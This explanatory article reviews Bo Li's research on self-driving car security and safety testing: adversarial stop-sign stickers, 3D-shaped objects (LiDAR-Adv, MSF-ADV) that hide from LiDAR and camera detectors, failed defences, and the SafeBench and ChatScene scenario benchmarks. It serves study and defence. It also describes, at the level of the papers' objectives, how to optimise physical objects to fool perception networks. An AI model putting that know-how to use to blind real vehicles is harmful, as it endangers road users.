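# Bo Li's research on the security and safety testing of autonomous driving

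## What did Bo Li and her co-authors set out to test in self-driving cars?

Bo Li is a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign who works on trustworthy machine learning, studying how learned systems fail and how to make them fail less. Self-driving cars are one of her recurring test cases. Since 2017, she and several teams of co-authors have set out to test whether someone can alter or build a physical object so that a car's software misreads or misses it. They have also tested how driving systems behave in dangerous traffic situations that rarely come up in ordinary test drives.

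Li earned her doctorate at Vanderbilt University in 2016, did postdoctoral research with Dawn Song at the University of California, Berkeley, and joined the Illinois faculty in 2018, according to the University of Chicago's profile page, *Bo Li*. She also holds a research post at Chicago. MIT Technology Review's Innovators Under 35 profile reports that a few autonomous-vehicle companies use her techniques to make their models more robust.

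### Who did the work

Yulong Cao and Chaowei Xiao, who were both at the University of Michigan when the work began, appear near the top of the author lists on the sensor papers. *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) has seven authors, with Li last. Two of them worked at Baidu, the Chinese company whose driving software the team attacked. Qi Alfred Chen of the University of California, Irvine, joined the team for the follow-up, *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which has nine authors, again with Li last.

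Li's group worked on traffic situations with Ding Zhao's group at Carnegie Mellon University. The main product of this work is a test platform, which Xu, Ding and colleagues (2022) built and described in *SafeBench*. Chejian Xu of Illinois and Wenhao Ding of Carnegie Mellon share the lead on that paper, with Zhao listed eighth and Li ninth. These four also wrote a survey of the field with two other researchers, with Li listed fifth and Zhao last. In computer science, the last author is usually a senior researcher who guided the project, and the first authors are usually those who built and measured things. Author order doesn't show who had which idea, so the results below are credited to the teams.

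The bibliography dblp lists her as *Bo Li 0026* to distinguish her from more than a hundred other researchers with the same name. One of them, a statistician, worked from 2013 to 2024 at the same university as her, according to *Bo Li*, the statistician's page at Washington University in St. Louis.

The paper most likely to be misattributed to Bo Li is *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), which no one of that name co-wrote. Cao, Zhou and colleagues aimed laser pulses at a car's sensor to make its software report an obstacle that was not there, and succeeded about 75% of the time. Cao, Xiao and Chen are among the paper's nine authors, and it came out in the same month as the 2019 paper on adversarial objects. The laser attack adds a false obstacle, whereas the objects that Li's co-authors designed hide a real one.

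### From sensors to steering

A self-driving car's software works in stages. Sensors record the surroundings, and perception software converts the recordings into a list of objects, each with a position, size and type. Prediction software estimates where each object will go next. Planning software chooses a path and decides whether to stop, yield or change lanes, and control software converts the plan into steering, throttle and braking. Each stage relies mainly on the previous stage's output, so if perception leaves an obstacle off the list, the planning software lacks the information it needs to brake for it.

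The first stage of this chain relies mainly on cameras and LiDAR. A camera records colour and brightness, which helps software tell a pedestrian from a post, but a single image contains no direct measurement of distance. A LiDAR sensor fires laser pulses in many directions and times their echoes. Light travels at speed *c*, so an echo that returns after time *t* comes from a surface at distance *ct*/2. For a surface 30 metres away, the round trip takes about a fifth of a microsecond. Together, these measurements form a point cloud, a set of 3D points that trace the surfaces around the car.

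The points can be sparse. Cao, Zhou and colleagues used a small sensor with 16 lasers set two degrees apart. At 30 metres, neighbouring beams are about a metre apart in height, so a traffic cone might reflect one beam or none. Many cars carry denser sensors, but small objects still return far fewer points than a car or a wall does.

Software must then decide which points make up an obstacle. In the security papers, Li and her co-authors study this step in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, which had more than 100 partners by 2019. Apollo first uses a detailed map to discard points that lie off the road. It then divides the remaining area into a grid of 512 by 512 cells and summarises the points in each cell with eight numbers, such as their greatest height, mean height and count. A neural network uses this grid to estimate the probability that each cell belongs to an obstacle.

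Apollo groups cells that score above 0.5 into clusters. It drops a cluster if its average confidence is 0.1 or lower, or if it contains three points or fewer. It draws a box around each remaining cluster and tracks the boxes from one scan to the next. An object can return many laser points and still never reach the planner if the network scores its cells too low, and an attacker who knows the network can try to cause this.

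### The stop-sign stickers

Attacks of this type rely on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets them wrong. Suppose a classifier *f* assigns the correct label *y* to an image *x*. The attacker looks for an image *x′* close to *x* for which *f*(*x′*) is not *y*. In a targeted attack, *f*(*x′*) must equal a wrong label *y\** that the attacker has picked in advance.

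Most early adversarial examples were digital files with tiny changes to their pixels. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues set out to test whether changes to a real object would still fool a classifier as a camera approached from different distances and angles. Li was fourth of the nine authors and still at Berkeley. The team chose road signs, partly because an attacker can reach a sign without getting into a car's computer.

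A physical attack has to overcome problems that a digital one avoids. A camera may not register very small changes, a printer cannot reproduce every colour, and the attacker controls the sign but not the scenery behind it. The team wrote these constraints into one optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \lambda\,\lVert M\cdot\delta\rVert_p \;+\; \mathrm{NPS} \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\, J\big(f(x_i+T_i(M\cdot\delta)),\,y^*\big)$$

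Here *δ* is the change to the sign's colours, and the mask *M* confines it to chosen patches of the surface. The first term penalises large changes, with *λ* setting how heavily. The second, the "non-printability score", penalises colours that a printer cannot produce. The third measures how far the classifier's output is from the wrong label the attacker wants, averaged over many real photographs of the sign and synthetic variations on them. *T* moves and rotates the stickers along with the sign in each picture.

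To decide where the stickers should go, the team first ran an optimiser over the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured few changes, and found where the changes clustered. They then ran it again with the changes limited to patches over those areas. They printed the patches, cut them out and stuck them on the sign. The stickers are black and white and look like graffiti.

The team tested the method on two sign classifiers they had trained themselves. One was trained on 17 common American signs and correctly labelled 91% of its test images. The other was trained on German signs, with American stop signs swapped in, and had an accuracy of 95.7%. In the laboratory, the team photographed the altered signs from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. They counted a success only if the classifier gave the chosen wrong label and had correctly labelled a clean sign from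 the same position.

The American classifier labeled a printed poster of a subtly altered stop sign "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 positions. It made the same error in all 15 for a real stop sign with abstract stickers, and in 10 when the stickers looked like graffiti lettering. The German classifier labeled a stop sign with abstract stickers "Speed Limit 80" in 12 of 15 positions. Some of the margins were small. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, for example, the American classifier's confidence was 0.37 for "Speed Limit 45" and 0.31 for "Stop".

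For the road test, the team fixed a smartphone to a car and filmed while driving towards the sign from about 250 feet away, at up to 20 miles an hour. They classified every tenth frame. The poster attack succeeded in 100% of those frames, and the abstract stickers succeeded in 84.8% with the American classifier and 87.5% with the German one. Both the laboratory and road figures come from white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's internal workings.

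The experiment did not use a self-driving car, and a person cropped every image to the sign before the classifier received it. With semi-random cropping instead, the targeted success rate fell to 70% on the American classifier and 60% on the German one, although they still gave a wrong label in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively. Cropping matters because a car needs a detector to find the sign in the whole scene before a classifier can label it.

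Lu and colleagues made this point in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), using data that Li and her co-authors had shared. Eykholt's team replied with an improved attack that did work on the YOLO detector. The original study shows that a model can be highly accurate on ordinary images and still fail almost every time on images designed to fool it. It does not establish what a complete car would do at that junction. Li later told the South China Morning Post that the experiment had shown the public how much security matters in AI.

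### Why a second sensor looked like protection

Stickers change a surface's colour but not its shape. A laser pulse takes the same time to travel to a red panel and back as to a white one, so stickers don't move the points in the point cloud. LiDAR is not completely immune to them, because it also records how strongly each pulse reflects, and Apollo includes that strength among its eight numbers per cell. But image attacks work through visible light, and Cao and colleagues note in the 2019 paper on adversarial objects that nobody had shown how to adapt one to invisible laser beams.

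This seemed to favour multi-sensor fusion, in which software combines the outputs of several sensors into one list of objects. Some designs use a neural network for this, while others, including Apollo, use hand-written rules to match detections and decide which sensor takes priority. Engineers adopted fusion mainly for accuracy, since it combines texture from cameras with depth from LiDAR, and neither sensor provides both.

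Security researchers then saw a further benefit in combining cameras with LiDAR. An attacker could mislead the camera with stickers or the LiDAR with a laser, but misleading both at once would take two precisely synchronised tools. As long as one sensor remained accurate, some fusion method could use it to correct the other.

The argument has two weaknesses. First, it claims only that a suitable fusion method exists, not that the methods in use behave that way. When camera and LiDAR disagree, the software still has to decide which is right. Second, it assumes that no single change to the world affects both sensors, but a change in shape does. A dented or bulging surface moves the points in a point cloud and also alters the shading and outline in a photograph. Cao and colleagues built their 2021 attack on this observation, using a 3D-printed object instead of stickers and lasers. Fusion remains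 a concern, and *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on car perception, calls it an "emerging threat" in its title.

### Security and safety testing

The attacks are security tests, which check whether someone can make the car fail on purpose. The attacker chooses the time and place, so it matters little how rarely the input that causes the failure would occur by chance. One reliable attack is enough to prove that the weakness exists. Researchers usually measure the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the system makes the error the attacker wanted.

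Safety testing examines how the car copes with dangerous traffic when nobody has tampered with anything, such as when another driver runs a red light or a cyclist appears in the middle of a turn. The main difficulty is that these situations are rare. Xu and colleagues put the rate at about one safety-critical situation per 30,000 miles of driving. A test fleet that covers a million miles would therefore meet about 33 of them, spread over every type of road, weather and manoeuvre, which is too few to compare two driving systems with any confidence. Xu and colleagues say that conventional testing needs hundreds of millions of miles. Logs of everyday driving also contain very few crashes to learn from, as Ding, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation*. This scarcity is the reason for generating dangerous situations artificially.

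Although the two projects have different aims, both use an algorithm to search for conditions under which the system fails. In the security papers, it varies the shape of an object, while in much of the scenario work it varies the movements of other road users. Such a search can show that a failure is possible, and often how easily it occurs. It does not by itself show how likely that failure is on an ordinary drive, which matters a great deal for safety but relatively little for security.

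Running such a search with real cars would mean crashing them thousands of times, so SafeBench uses CARLA, an open-source simulator. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues introduced it in *CARLA* (2017), with ready-made streets and vehicles and adjustable sensors and weather. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still describes the simulator as a standard platform for developing and comparing driving algorithms.

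## Can an object be shaped so that both LiDAR and cameras miss it?

An object can be shaped so that both LiDAR and cameras miss it on the two open-source driving systems that Li and her co-authors attacked. Most of the evidence comes from digitally rendered objects, and none comes from a car driving itself on a real road. Their 2019 method, LiDAR-Adv, shapes an object that LiDAR software fails to detect, and their 2021 method, MSF-ADV (for multi-sensor fusion), shapes one that both LiDAR and camera software miss.

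### Hiding a box from LiDAR

Most white-box attacks rely on gradients. A gradient measures how a model's output would change if each input changed slightly, so an attacker can use it to improve an object in many small steps. For LiDAR, the attacker needs to know how moving a patch of the object's surface would change the network's confidence that an obstacle is there. This is hard to calculate because the laser scan happens in the physical world and Apollo then sorts the laser points into grid cells.

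Cao and colleagues simulated the LiDAR scan. They represented the object as a mesh, a surface made of small triangles that meet at corners called vertices. They took the directions of the laser beams from a real scan of a road and calculated where each beam would hit the mesh. Where the object blocked a beam, they replaced the background point behind it with a point on the object's surface. Moving a vertex slightly also moves the nearby points slightly, so a gradient can pass through this step.

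The sorting step was harder. Apollo counts the points in each cell, and these counts change only when a point crosses from one cell to another. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so the optimiser cannot use it to adjust the object's shape. The team replaced this count with a "soft count", which divides each point among the eight nearest cells according to how close it is to their centres, so the shares change gradually as the point moves. The same method gives smooth versions of the height and reflection features that Apollo calculates for each cell.

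The optimiser then moved the vertices to lower the network's confidence in the area around the object, with penalties for rough surfaces and large movements. The team started from cubes with edges of 50 and 75 centimetres and tested the reshaped objects on Apollo 2.0 in 45 combinations of position and orientation. Apollo missed the 50-centimetre object in 32 of the 45 cases and the 75-centimetre object in 23.

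The team also tried a black-box search, which needs only the system's outputs. In each round, it made 500 randomly altered shapes and kept the best five. The search succeeded in 28 of 45 cases for the smaller object and 16 of 45 for the larger one, though the shapes were rougher. Knowing the network's internal workings helped, but it added only four successes for the smaller object.

LiDAR-Adv can change an object's label instead of hiding it. Starting from simple solids such as cubes and spheres, the team got Apollo to report their chosen label in 75% of attempts. In one case it reported a pedestrian.

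All these figures come from rendered scans. For a physical test, the team optimised one shape over a range of positions and angles, 3D-printed it at full size and put it on a road. They drove past it in a car with a LiDAR sensor and ran the recordings through Apollo's LiDAR software. The software missed the object in all 36 frames, while it missed a plain box of the same size in 6 of 18. Successive frames from a moving car resemble one another, so 36 misses are weaker evidence than 36 separate trials would be.

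### One shape for two sensors

LiDAR-Adv targets only LiDAR, so a system that fuses LiDAR and camera data could still detect the object. MSF-ADV, which Cao and colleagues presented at the 2021 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, changes an object's shape to fool both sensors at once. At every step, it renders the same mesh as both laser points and pixels, using the measured positions of the LiDAR and camera on the car to keep the two views consistent. The team did not change the object's colours, because doing so would make the object more conspicuous and harder to print.

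If *S* is the normal object and *S′* the altered one, the attack solves this problem:

$$\min_{S'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\,L_{\mathrm{det}}(t(S'))+\lambda\,L_{\mathrm{smooth}}(S',S)\,\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert S'-S\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$$

The first term, *L*<sub>det</sub>, adds the LiDAR network's confidence that the object is there to the camera network's. The team minimised this sum because Apollo's hand-written fusion rules have no useful gradient. If neither network detects the object, no such rule can add it to the car's list of obstacles.

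The second term penalises moving neighbouring vertices in different directions, and also keeps the object from sinking below the road. The weight *λ* sets the strength of this term. The average runs over a set *T* of shifts and rotations, which place the object between 5 and 35 metres ahead and turn it by up to 5 degrees. The limit *ε* stops any vertex from moving more than 2 centimetres along any axis. The main target was a traffic cone one metre tall, so the changes to its shape are shallow dents and bulges.

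Printing a shape whose triangles cut through each other takes a more precise and expensive printer. The smoothness term reduced the share of such triangles in the altered cone from about 89% to about 14%, and the attack still succeeded in every scene.

### How the soft count works

The paper includes a small example of the soft count. Take a laser point *p* at (0.8, 0.7, 0.1) and a cell *c* that is one unit long in each direction, with its centre at (1, 1, 0). The point is less than half a unit from the centre along every axis, so it is inside the cell, and the true count is 1. The simplest soft count multiplies three closeness scores, one for each axis:

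$$\mathrm{soft}(p,c)=(1-|1-0.8|)\,(1-|1-0.7|)\,(1-|0-0.1|)=0.8\times0.7\times0.9=0.504$$

The other 0.496 goes to the seven neighbouring cells, although the point is not in any of them. This version has a usable gradient, but it gives the network inputs quite different from the ones Apollo would calculate. A shape that fools the approximation may therefore fail against the real software.

To reduce the error, the team replaced each distance |*a* − *b*| with a steep S-shaped curve:

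$$d(a,b)=\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\!\big(\mu\,(|a-b|-\tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

The curve is close to 0 when the point is less than half a unit from the centre and close to 1 when it is further away. With the steepness *μ* set to 100, the curve maps all three distances in the example to almost exactly 0, and the soft count becomes about 1. LiDAR-Adv had already used a less steep version of the curve.

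The attack's success depended heavily on the curve's steepness, *μ*. In a check on 20 scenes, the attack succeeded in 100% with *μ* at 100, but in 75% with *μ* at 10 and 60% with *μ* at 1,000. A likely explanation is that a gentle curve makes the point count inaccurate, while a very steep one is so flat on either side of the border that the gradient disappears again.

### Tests on rendered scenes

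The team tested MSF-ADV on detectors from Apollo and Autoware.AI, another open-source driving system. They combined two versions of Apollo's LiDAR network with two camera networks, Apollo's own and YOLOv3, to make four pairs. The objects were traffic cones, benches and toy cars big enough for a child to sit in.

For each kind of object, the researchers chose 100 scenes in which the detectors always found the normal version. The scenes came from KITTI, a public collection of camera and LiDAR recordings from real roads. They placed the objects 7 metres ahead, which they give as the braking distance at 25 miles an hour. An attack counted as a success only if both the LiDAR and camera networks missed the object. This is a strict standard, since real fusion rules might discard an object that only one network had found.

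The cone and the bench went undetected in all 100 scenes with every pair of networks the team tested them on. The toy car went undetected in 91% to 97% of scenes, depending on the pair. When the team cut the limit on vertex movement from 2 centimetres to 1, the cone's success rate was still 93%, and at half a centimetre it was 76%.

Two comparisons show that the optimisation, and not just the dents, caused the misses. When the team moved the cone's vertices at random by about the same average distance, both networks missed it in only 8% of scenes. A genetic algorithm, which improves shapes by trial and error without using gradients, reached 9%, even though it tried twice as many shapes per scene. That is far below the black-box results for LiDAR-Adv, but the tasks were different. The 2021 search had to fool two networks and could not move a vertex more than 2 centimetres along any axis, whereas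 the 2019 search had no fixed limit.

MSF-ADV optimises a shape for a particular scene, so the high success rates do not mean that one cone fooled the detectors on 100 different roads. The team assumes that the attacker has already recorded camera images and LiDAR scans of the target road. In further rendered tests at distances between 5 and 35 metres within a scene, the cone's success rate averaged more than 95%. When the objective did not average over positions, the rate was about 80%.

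The team also showed 105 drivers pictures of cones rendered into road scenes. About 60% accepted the altered cone as a valid traffic cone, roughly the same share as for the normal one, so people did not find the altered shape more suspicious. Fewer accepted ordinary cones with broken shapes. Roughly 40% rejected even the normal cone, which suggests that the rendering was not very convincing.

### Tests with real sensors

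Early in the project, the team had access to a car with a high-end LiDAR sensor. They 3D-printed an altered cube with 75-centimetre edges, which looked like a rock, and drove around it on a rarely used road. The LiDAR network from Apollo 2.5 detected it in 1 of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for a plain box of the same size.

They then lost access to the car, so the paper has no camera figures from full-size tests. On their project page, Cao and colleagues describe a video in which Apollo's camera network also missed the cube, but they don't give a separate frame count for the camera.

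The team built a miniature road in the laboratory to test both sensors on the same printed object. They printed a road surface on A4 paper and a cone at 1:6.67 scale, about 15 centimetres tall. They photographed the scene with an iPhone, scanned it with a 16-laser LiDAR sensor, and enlarged the point clouds to full scale before running the detectors. Apollo 5.5's LiDAR and camera networks both missed the altered cone in 18 of 20 random positions, whereas at least one of them detected a normal cone in 19.

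This shows that the effect can survive printing and real sensors, which rendered tests can't show. But all 20 positions were inside a patch 6 centimetres square, about 45 centimetres from the sensors, which is equivalent to 3 to 3.5 metres at full scale. By the paper's estimate, a car at 25 miles an hour needs 7 metres to brake, so it would have to detect the cone well before getting that close. The team chose the patch because the detectors found the normal cone most reliably there. That makes the comparison fair, but only the rendered tests cover the distances that matter most for braking.

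### A simulated crash

The component-level tests described so far examine detectors, not the behaviour of a whole vehicle. Missing an object may not cause a crash if, for example, the detector finds it a moment later. For a system-level test, the team connected Apollo 5.0 to the driving simulator LGSVL and had it drive at 30 kilometres an hour along a single-lane road with a cone in the middle.

The car crashed in all 100 runs with the altered cone but stopped every time with a normal one. The logs show that both detectors missed the altered cone in every frame, so the car never braked.

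The simulation supports the claim that a missed cone leads to a collision in Apollo, but offers much less evidence about how often this would happen in varied conditions. All 100 runs used the same road and the same kind of cone, and differed only by small random variations in the simulator and in the timing of sensor messages. The cameras and laser scans were also simulated. Cao and colleagues did not repeat the test with a real self-driving car because of the cost and danger.

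Some cars have a separate emergency-braking system, often based on radar or ultrasonic sensors, that might stop them even when the main software misses an obstacle. The team argues that this backup is unreliable, citing tests by the American motoring organisation AAA in which such systems on popular cars failed 60% of the time.

### What the attacker needs to know

MSF-ADV's main results come from white-box attacks, which require knowing the internals of the networks being attacked. Anyone can download Apollo's networks, but most companies keep theirs secret. The team suggests that an attacker could buy or rent a car and reverse-engineer its software, or design an object for a known system and hope that it also works on an unknown one.

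They tested the second option by using toy cars designed for one pair of networks against the other pairs, and succeeded about 75% of the time on average. This figure probably overstates how well the attack would work on an unfamiliar car. The team built its four pairs from two LiDAR networks and two camera networks, so each pair shared a network with two of the other three, and in those cases the attacker already knew one of the two networks under attack. On their project page, Cao and colleagues say that results from two driving systems may not be enough for general conclusions, and that they don't know whether other companies' cars are vulnerable.

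The paper also covers only fusion by hand-written rules. The objective could target detectors that use a neural network for fusion, but the team left this test for later. In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) adapted MSF-ADV to two such detectors. It succeeded in 73% of rendered trials on one and 3% on the other.

The team released its code and data, so other researchers can at least check the original work. Few studies of adversarial objects do the same, according to *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

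By May 2021, the team had told 31 companies that develop or test self-driving cars about the attack. Nineteen had replied, and most of those were still investigating whether it affected them.

### Attempts at a defence

A defence against MSF-ADV needs to protect only one of the two networks, because the attack fails if either one detects the object. Even so, Cao and colleagues found no defence that reliably stopped it.

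They first tried four ways of cleaning up the sensor data before it reaches the networks: reducing its numerical precision, smoothing it, compressing the images, and passing them through a network that reconstructs them. The best was median smoothing, which replaces each pixel or laser point with the median of its neighbourhood. It cut the cone's success rate from 100% to 66% without making the system miss normal cones. Stronger filtering eventually made the networks miss normal cones as well.

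Retraining was no better. The team could retrain only YOLOv3, since Baidu had not released the training data for Apollo's networks. After the team added altered benches to the training images, the attack still succeeded 69% of the time. After adversarial training, which generates new attacks against the network as it learns, the attack succeeded 95% of the time. Adversarial training is usually one of the stronger defences, but rendering and optimising a 3D object at every training step is slow, so the team allowed only two optimisation steps per object. They suspect that this made the attacks too weak for the network to learn much from.

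Even the 66% figure may make the defence look stronger than it is, because the team did not redesign the cone to get past the smoothing. Earlier research had shown that attackers who know about any of the four filters can work around it. The team did not test certified defences, which offer a mathematical guarantee, because the available ones covered only small digital changes to flat images.

Cao and colleagues recommend adding more cameras and LiDAR sensors around the car, so that one shape would have to fool the software from several angles at once. They also suggest adding radar, but warn that changing an object's shape may affect radar too. They tested neither idea. Zhu, Miao and colleagues later hid a car from a system that combined all three types of sensor, using small panels of metal foil and coloured patches instead of a specially shaped object (*Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor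 Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, 2024).

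## How do generated traffic scenarios test a driving system, and what did they find?

Generated traffic scenarios test a driving system by putting it on a set route in a simulator and moving the other road users in ways that make a crash likely. On the SafeBench platform, four simple driving systems crashed in 60% to 83% of the dangerous scenarios. The team had kept only scenarios that made at least two of those systems crash, so these figures do not estimate the risk on a real road.

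### Searching for dangerous traffic

In their joint survey, Ding and colleagues write the search for dangerous scenarios as an optimisation problem:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta(x)}\big[g(F(x))\big]$$

Here *x* is a scenario, which consists of a road layout and the road users' starting positions and movements. *F* is the driving system, and *g* measures how badly it performs, for example by counting collisions. The generator's settings *θ* determine which scenarios it tends to produce. Ding and colleagues sort the methods into three families. Data-driven methods replay or imitate recorded traffic, adversarial methods use the driving system's reactions to find its weak points, and knowledge-based methods apply traffic rules or physical limits.

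Members of the two groups had already built an adversarial generator. In *Multimodal Safety-Critical Scenarios Generation for Decision-Making Algorithms Evaluation* (2020), Ding, Li, Zhao and two co-authors trained it to cover several kinds of danger rather than just one, and used it to compare six learning algorithms on a navigation task. But each research team used its own simulator, scenarios and measures, which made results hard to compare. SafeBench puts several generators and driving systems on one platform.

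### How SafeBench builds a test

SafeBench uses eight situations from a list of common pre-crash situations compiled for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. In two of them, a pedestrian or cyclist appears in front of the ego vehicle, the car under test, as it drives straight on or turns. In two more, the ego vehicle must pass a slow or stationary vehicle by changing lanes or using the oncoming lane. In the other four, which happen at junctions, another vehicle runs a red light, comes straight on while the ego vehicle turns left, crosses in front of it as it turns right, or meets it where there are no traffic lights.

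Xu and colleagues laid out ten routes for each situation, with different junctions, signs and numbers of lanes. They then used four generators to fill in the details:

- **Learning-to-collide** samples starting positions for the other road user and gradually shifts towards those that led to crashes. Its inventors designed it for a cyclist at a turning, and Xu and colleagues adapted it to all eight situations.
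- **AdvSim** starts from an existing path for another vehicle and alters it, using a simple model of how a car steers to keep the path drivable.
- **Carla Scenario Generator** follows hand-written rules and tries out combinations of settings on a grid.
- **Adversarial Trajectory Optimization** also alters paths, but searches only among those that satisfy explicit constraints.

Some of these searches need a driver that reacts to each attempt, so the team trained a surrogate model to act as the driver and excluded it from the results.

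The four generators produced 3,140 scenarios. The team ran each one against four driving systems and kept it if at least two of them crashed, which left 2,352. The team kept 389 of the 390 lane-changing scenarios, but only 164 of the 400 in which a pedestrian or cyclist appears during a turn.

### The overall score

SafeBench takes ten measurements of each driver. Four concern safety: collisions, red lights run, stop signs run and distance driven off the road. Three concern the task, namely how closely the car follows its route, how much of it the car completes and how long that takes. The last three are acceleration, turning speed and straying out of lane, which indicate how smoothly the car drives. The overall score is a weighted sum:

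$$OS=\sum_{i=1}^{10} w^i\,g(m^i)$$

The function *g* scales each measurement *m* to a value from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. The weights are 0.495 for collisions, 0.099 for each of the other safety measures, 0.05 for each task measure and 0.02 for each smoothness measure.

Collisions therefore make up about half the score, so a driver that crashed every time but did everything else perfectly would still get about 0.5. The weights also favour caution to an odd degree, since a car that never moved and was never hit would score at least 0.85.

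### Four drivers in ordinary and dangerous traffic

The drivers learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to a numerical reward. SAC, TD3, PPO and DDPG are four standard algorithms for this. In the main test, each driver received only four numbers: the distance to the next point on the route, its forward speed, its turning speed and whether a vehicle was ahead. A driver could not use these to detect a car approaching from the side, which is the danger in several of the situations. The team had also trained the drivers only in ordinary traffic.

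The ordinary scenarios in the comparison use the same situations, but CARLA's autopilot drives the other vehicles.

| Driver | Overall score, ordinary | Overall score, dangerous | Collision rate, dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.833 | 0.497 | 0.829 |
| TD3 | 0.830 | 0.518 | 0.783 |
| PPO | 0.819 | 0.622 | 0.603 |
| DDPG | 0.603 | 0.498 | 0.780 |

Xu and colleagues see a trade-off in these results, in which drivers that do well in ordinary traffic usually fail in dangerous traffic. SAC has the best ordinary score and the worst dangerous one, while PPO ranks third in ordinary traffic and first in dangerous traffic. But the evidence is weak. SAC comes last in dangerous traffic by only 0.001, and the top three ordinary scores are within 0.014 of one another. DDPG is far behind in ordinary traffic and has no compensating advantage in dangerous traffic. The paper gives no error bars, so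 some of these gaps may be due to chance.

The paper's appendix allows a better check because it adds drivers that also received direction information, an overhead map or a camera image. With direction information, TD3 scored best in both ordinary and dangerous traffic. With the map or the camera, the team tested only SAC and PPO, and PPO again did worse than SAC in ordinary traffic and better in dangerous traffic. Across all 11 combinations of algorithm and input, the correlation between the ordinary-traffic and dangerous-traffic scores is about −0.03, effectively zero.

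SAC and PPO still differ with three of the four types of input. The way the team built the scenarios may explain part of this difference. The surrogate model was a SAC driver, so the searches that used it targeted situations that SAC handles badly.

### Why the collision rates are not road risks

The selection step directly raised the collision rates. The surrogate crashed in 49% to 73% of scenarios before selection, depending on the generator, and in 77% to 81% afterwards. The four drivers' average collision rate was 75%, but it had to be around 50% or higher however well they drove elsewhere, because every selected scenario had already made at least two of them crash.

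The filter also makes it harder to compare drivers. The team chose the scenarios using only the drivers with four inputs, which gave any other driver a slight advantage. Drivers with richer inputs crashed less on average, and PPO's collision rate fell from 0.603 to 0.416 when it had the overhead map. Xu and colleagues credit the map, which is plausible because it shows vehicles to the side, but the way the scenarios were chosen may also explain part of the drop.

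A collision rate on SafeBench is the chance of a crash after one of these scenarios has begun. SafeBench does not measure how often each scenario occurs on real roads, so its collision rates cannot show the risk of a crash per mile.

### When a second sensor helped

SafeBench can also test perception separately from driving. In one test, Xu and colleagues placed cars, pedestrians and other objects in front of a simulated vehicle. They varied the model and colour of the cars, the body shape and skin colour of the pedestrians, and the direction each object faced. They then measured how well two detectors, SECOND (LiDAR only) and CLOCs (LiDAR and camera), found the cars.

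The team measured each detector's average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when the detector finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms. At the middle level of difficulty, SECOND fell from 86.8 to 59.8 and CLOCs from 76.5 to 62.0. CLOCs, which uses two sensors, started about 10 points behind SECOND and finished about 2 points ahead. When the team scored only each car's position as seen from above, the difference between the detectors' losses was larger, with SECOND losing 25 points and CLOCs 5.

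Xu and colleagues suggest that camera and LiDAR data complement each other and recommend fusing them. Fusion can still fail when an attack is designed to fool both sensors at once. MSF-ADV tuned the shape of a traffic cone to do this, and the cone escaped both sensors in every rendered scene. Xu and colleagues' tests did not include such an attack. A new paint colour mainly affects the camera, so the LiDAR can still find the car. Turning a car round affects both sensors, but nobody had tuned the angle to make both fail together.

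The results are compatible because a second sensor can help with variation that wasn't designed to fool it and still fail against an object designed to fool both sensors. SafeBench's result comes from one detector of each type, so it is weak evidence about sensor fusion in general.

In a related test, four models labeled every point in a LiDAR scan. Small shifts to individual points had almost no effect, but rearranging whole vehicles cut the overlap with the correct labels from 0.81 to 0.40 for the weakest model and from 0.96 to 0.88 for the strongest. Another attack builds on *Semantically Adversarial Scenario Generation with Explicit Knowledge Guidance* (2021), a joint method that represents a scene as a tree of parts so that rules can constrain it.

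### ChatScene: scenarios from a language model

SafeBench's generators mostly adjust positions and paths within a situation that a person has defined. In *ChatScene*, Zhang, Xu and Li (2024) used a large language model to invent the situation as well. In one of the model's descriptions, a pedestrian sprints out from behind a bus stop and halts in front of the car.

ChatScene assembles its simulations from a library of short code snippets, because the team found that when the language model wrote the simulation code itself, the code often would not run or called functions that did not exist. The team started the library with published examples, added more snippets with GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. ChatScene splits each description into three parts: what the other road user does, what the road looks like and where the other road user starts. It finds the snippet whose description best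 matches each part and joins the snippets into a program that CARLA can run.

The program leaves some values open, such as the other vehicle's speed. ChatScene ran 50 simulations for each scenario and route, and after every ten it narrowed the ranges of these values towards those that had caused crashes. It then kept the two runs with the lowest overall scores among those in which the surrogate crashed.

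ChatScene tested its scenarios on SafeBench's SAC, PPO and TD3 drivers. The average collision rate was 0.831, compared with 0.676 for Carla Scenario Generator, the best of the four earlier methods. ChatScene had the highest rate in all eight situations, and its scenarios were also more varied. However, it kept only two runs in 50, so selection may partly explain its higher collision rate, along with the language model's ideas.

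Zhang and colleagues also used the scenarios for training. They fine-tuned the surrogate driver on eight of the ten routes and tested it on the other two, using scenarios from all five generators. Its collision rate fell from 0.559 to 0.043 after training on ChatScene's scenarios, and to 0.135 with the next best set, from Adversarial Trajectory Optimization.

With longer training, the car learned to avoid crashes by stopping, which barely lowers its SafeBench score. The team therefore checked the driver at intervals during training and reported the version with the lowest collision rate among those that still completed more than 30% of the route. A car that drove up to the danger and then stopped permanently might still meet that threshold. The team also trained a separate driver for each of the eight situations, so the result does not show that one driver became safer in all of them.

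### DiffScene: dangerous but natural movement

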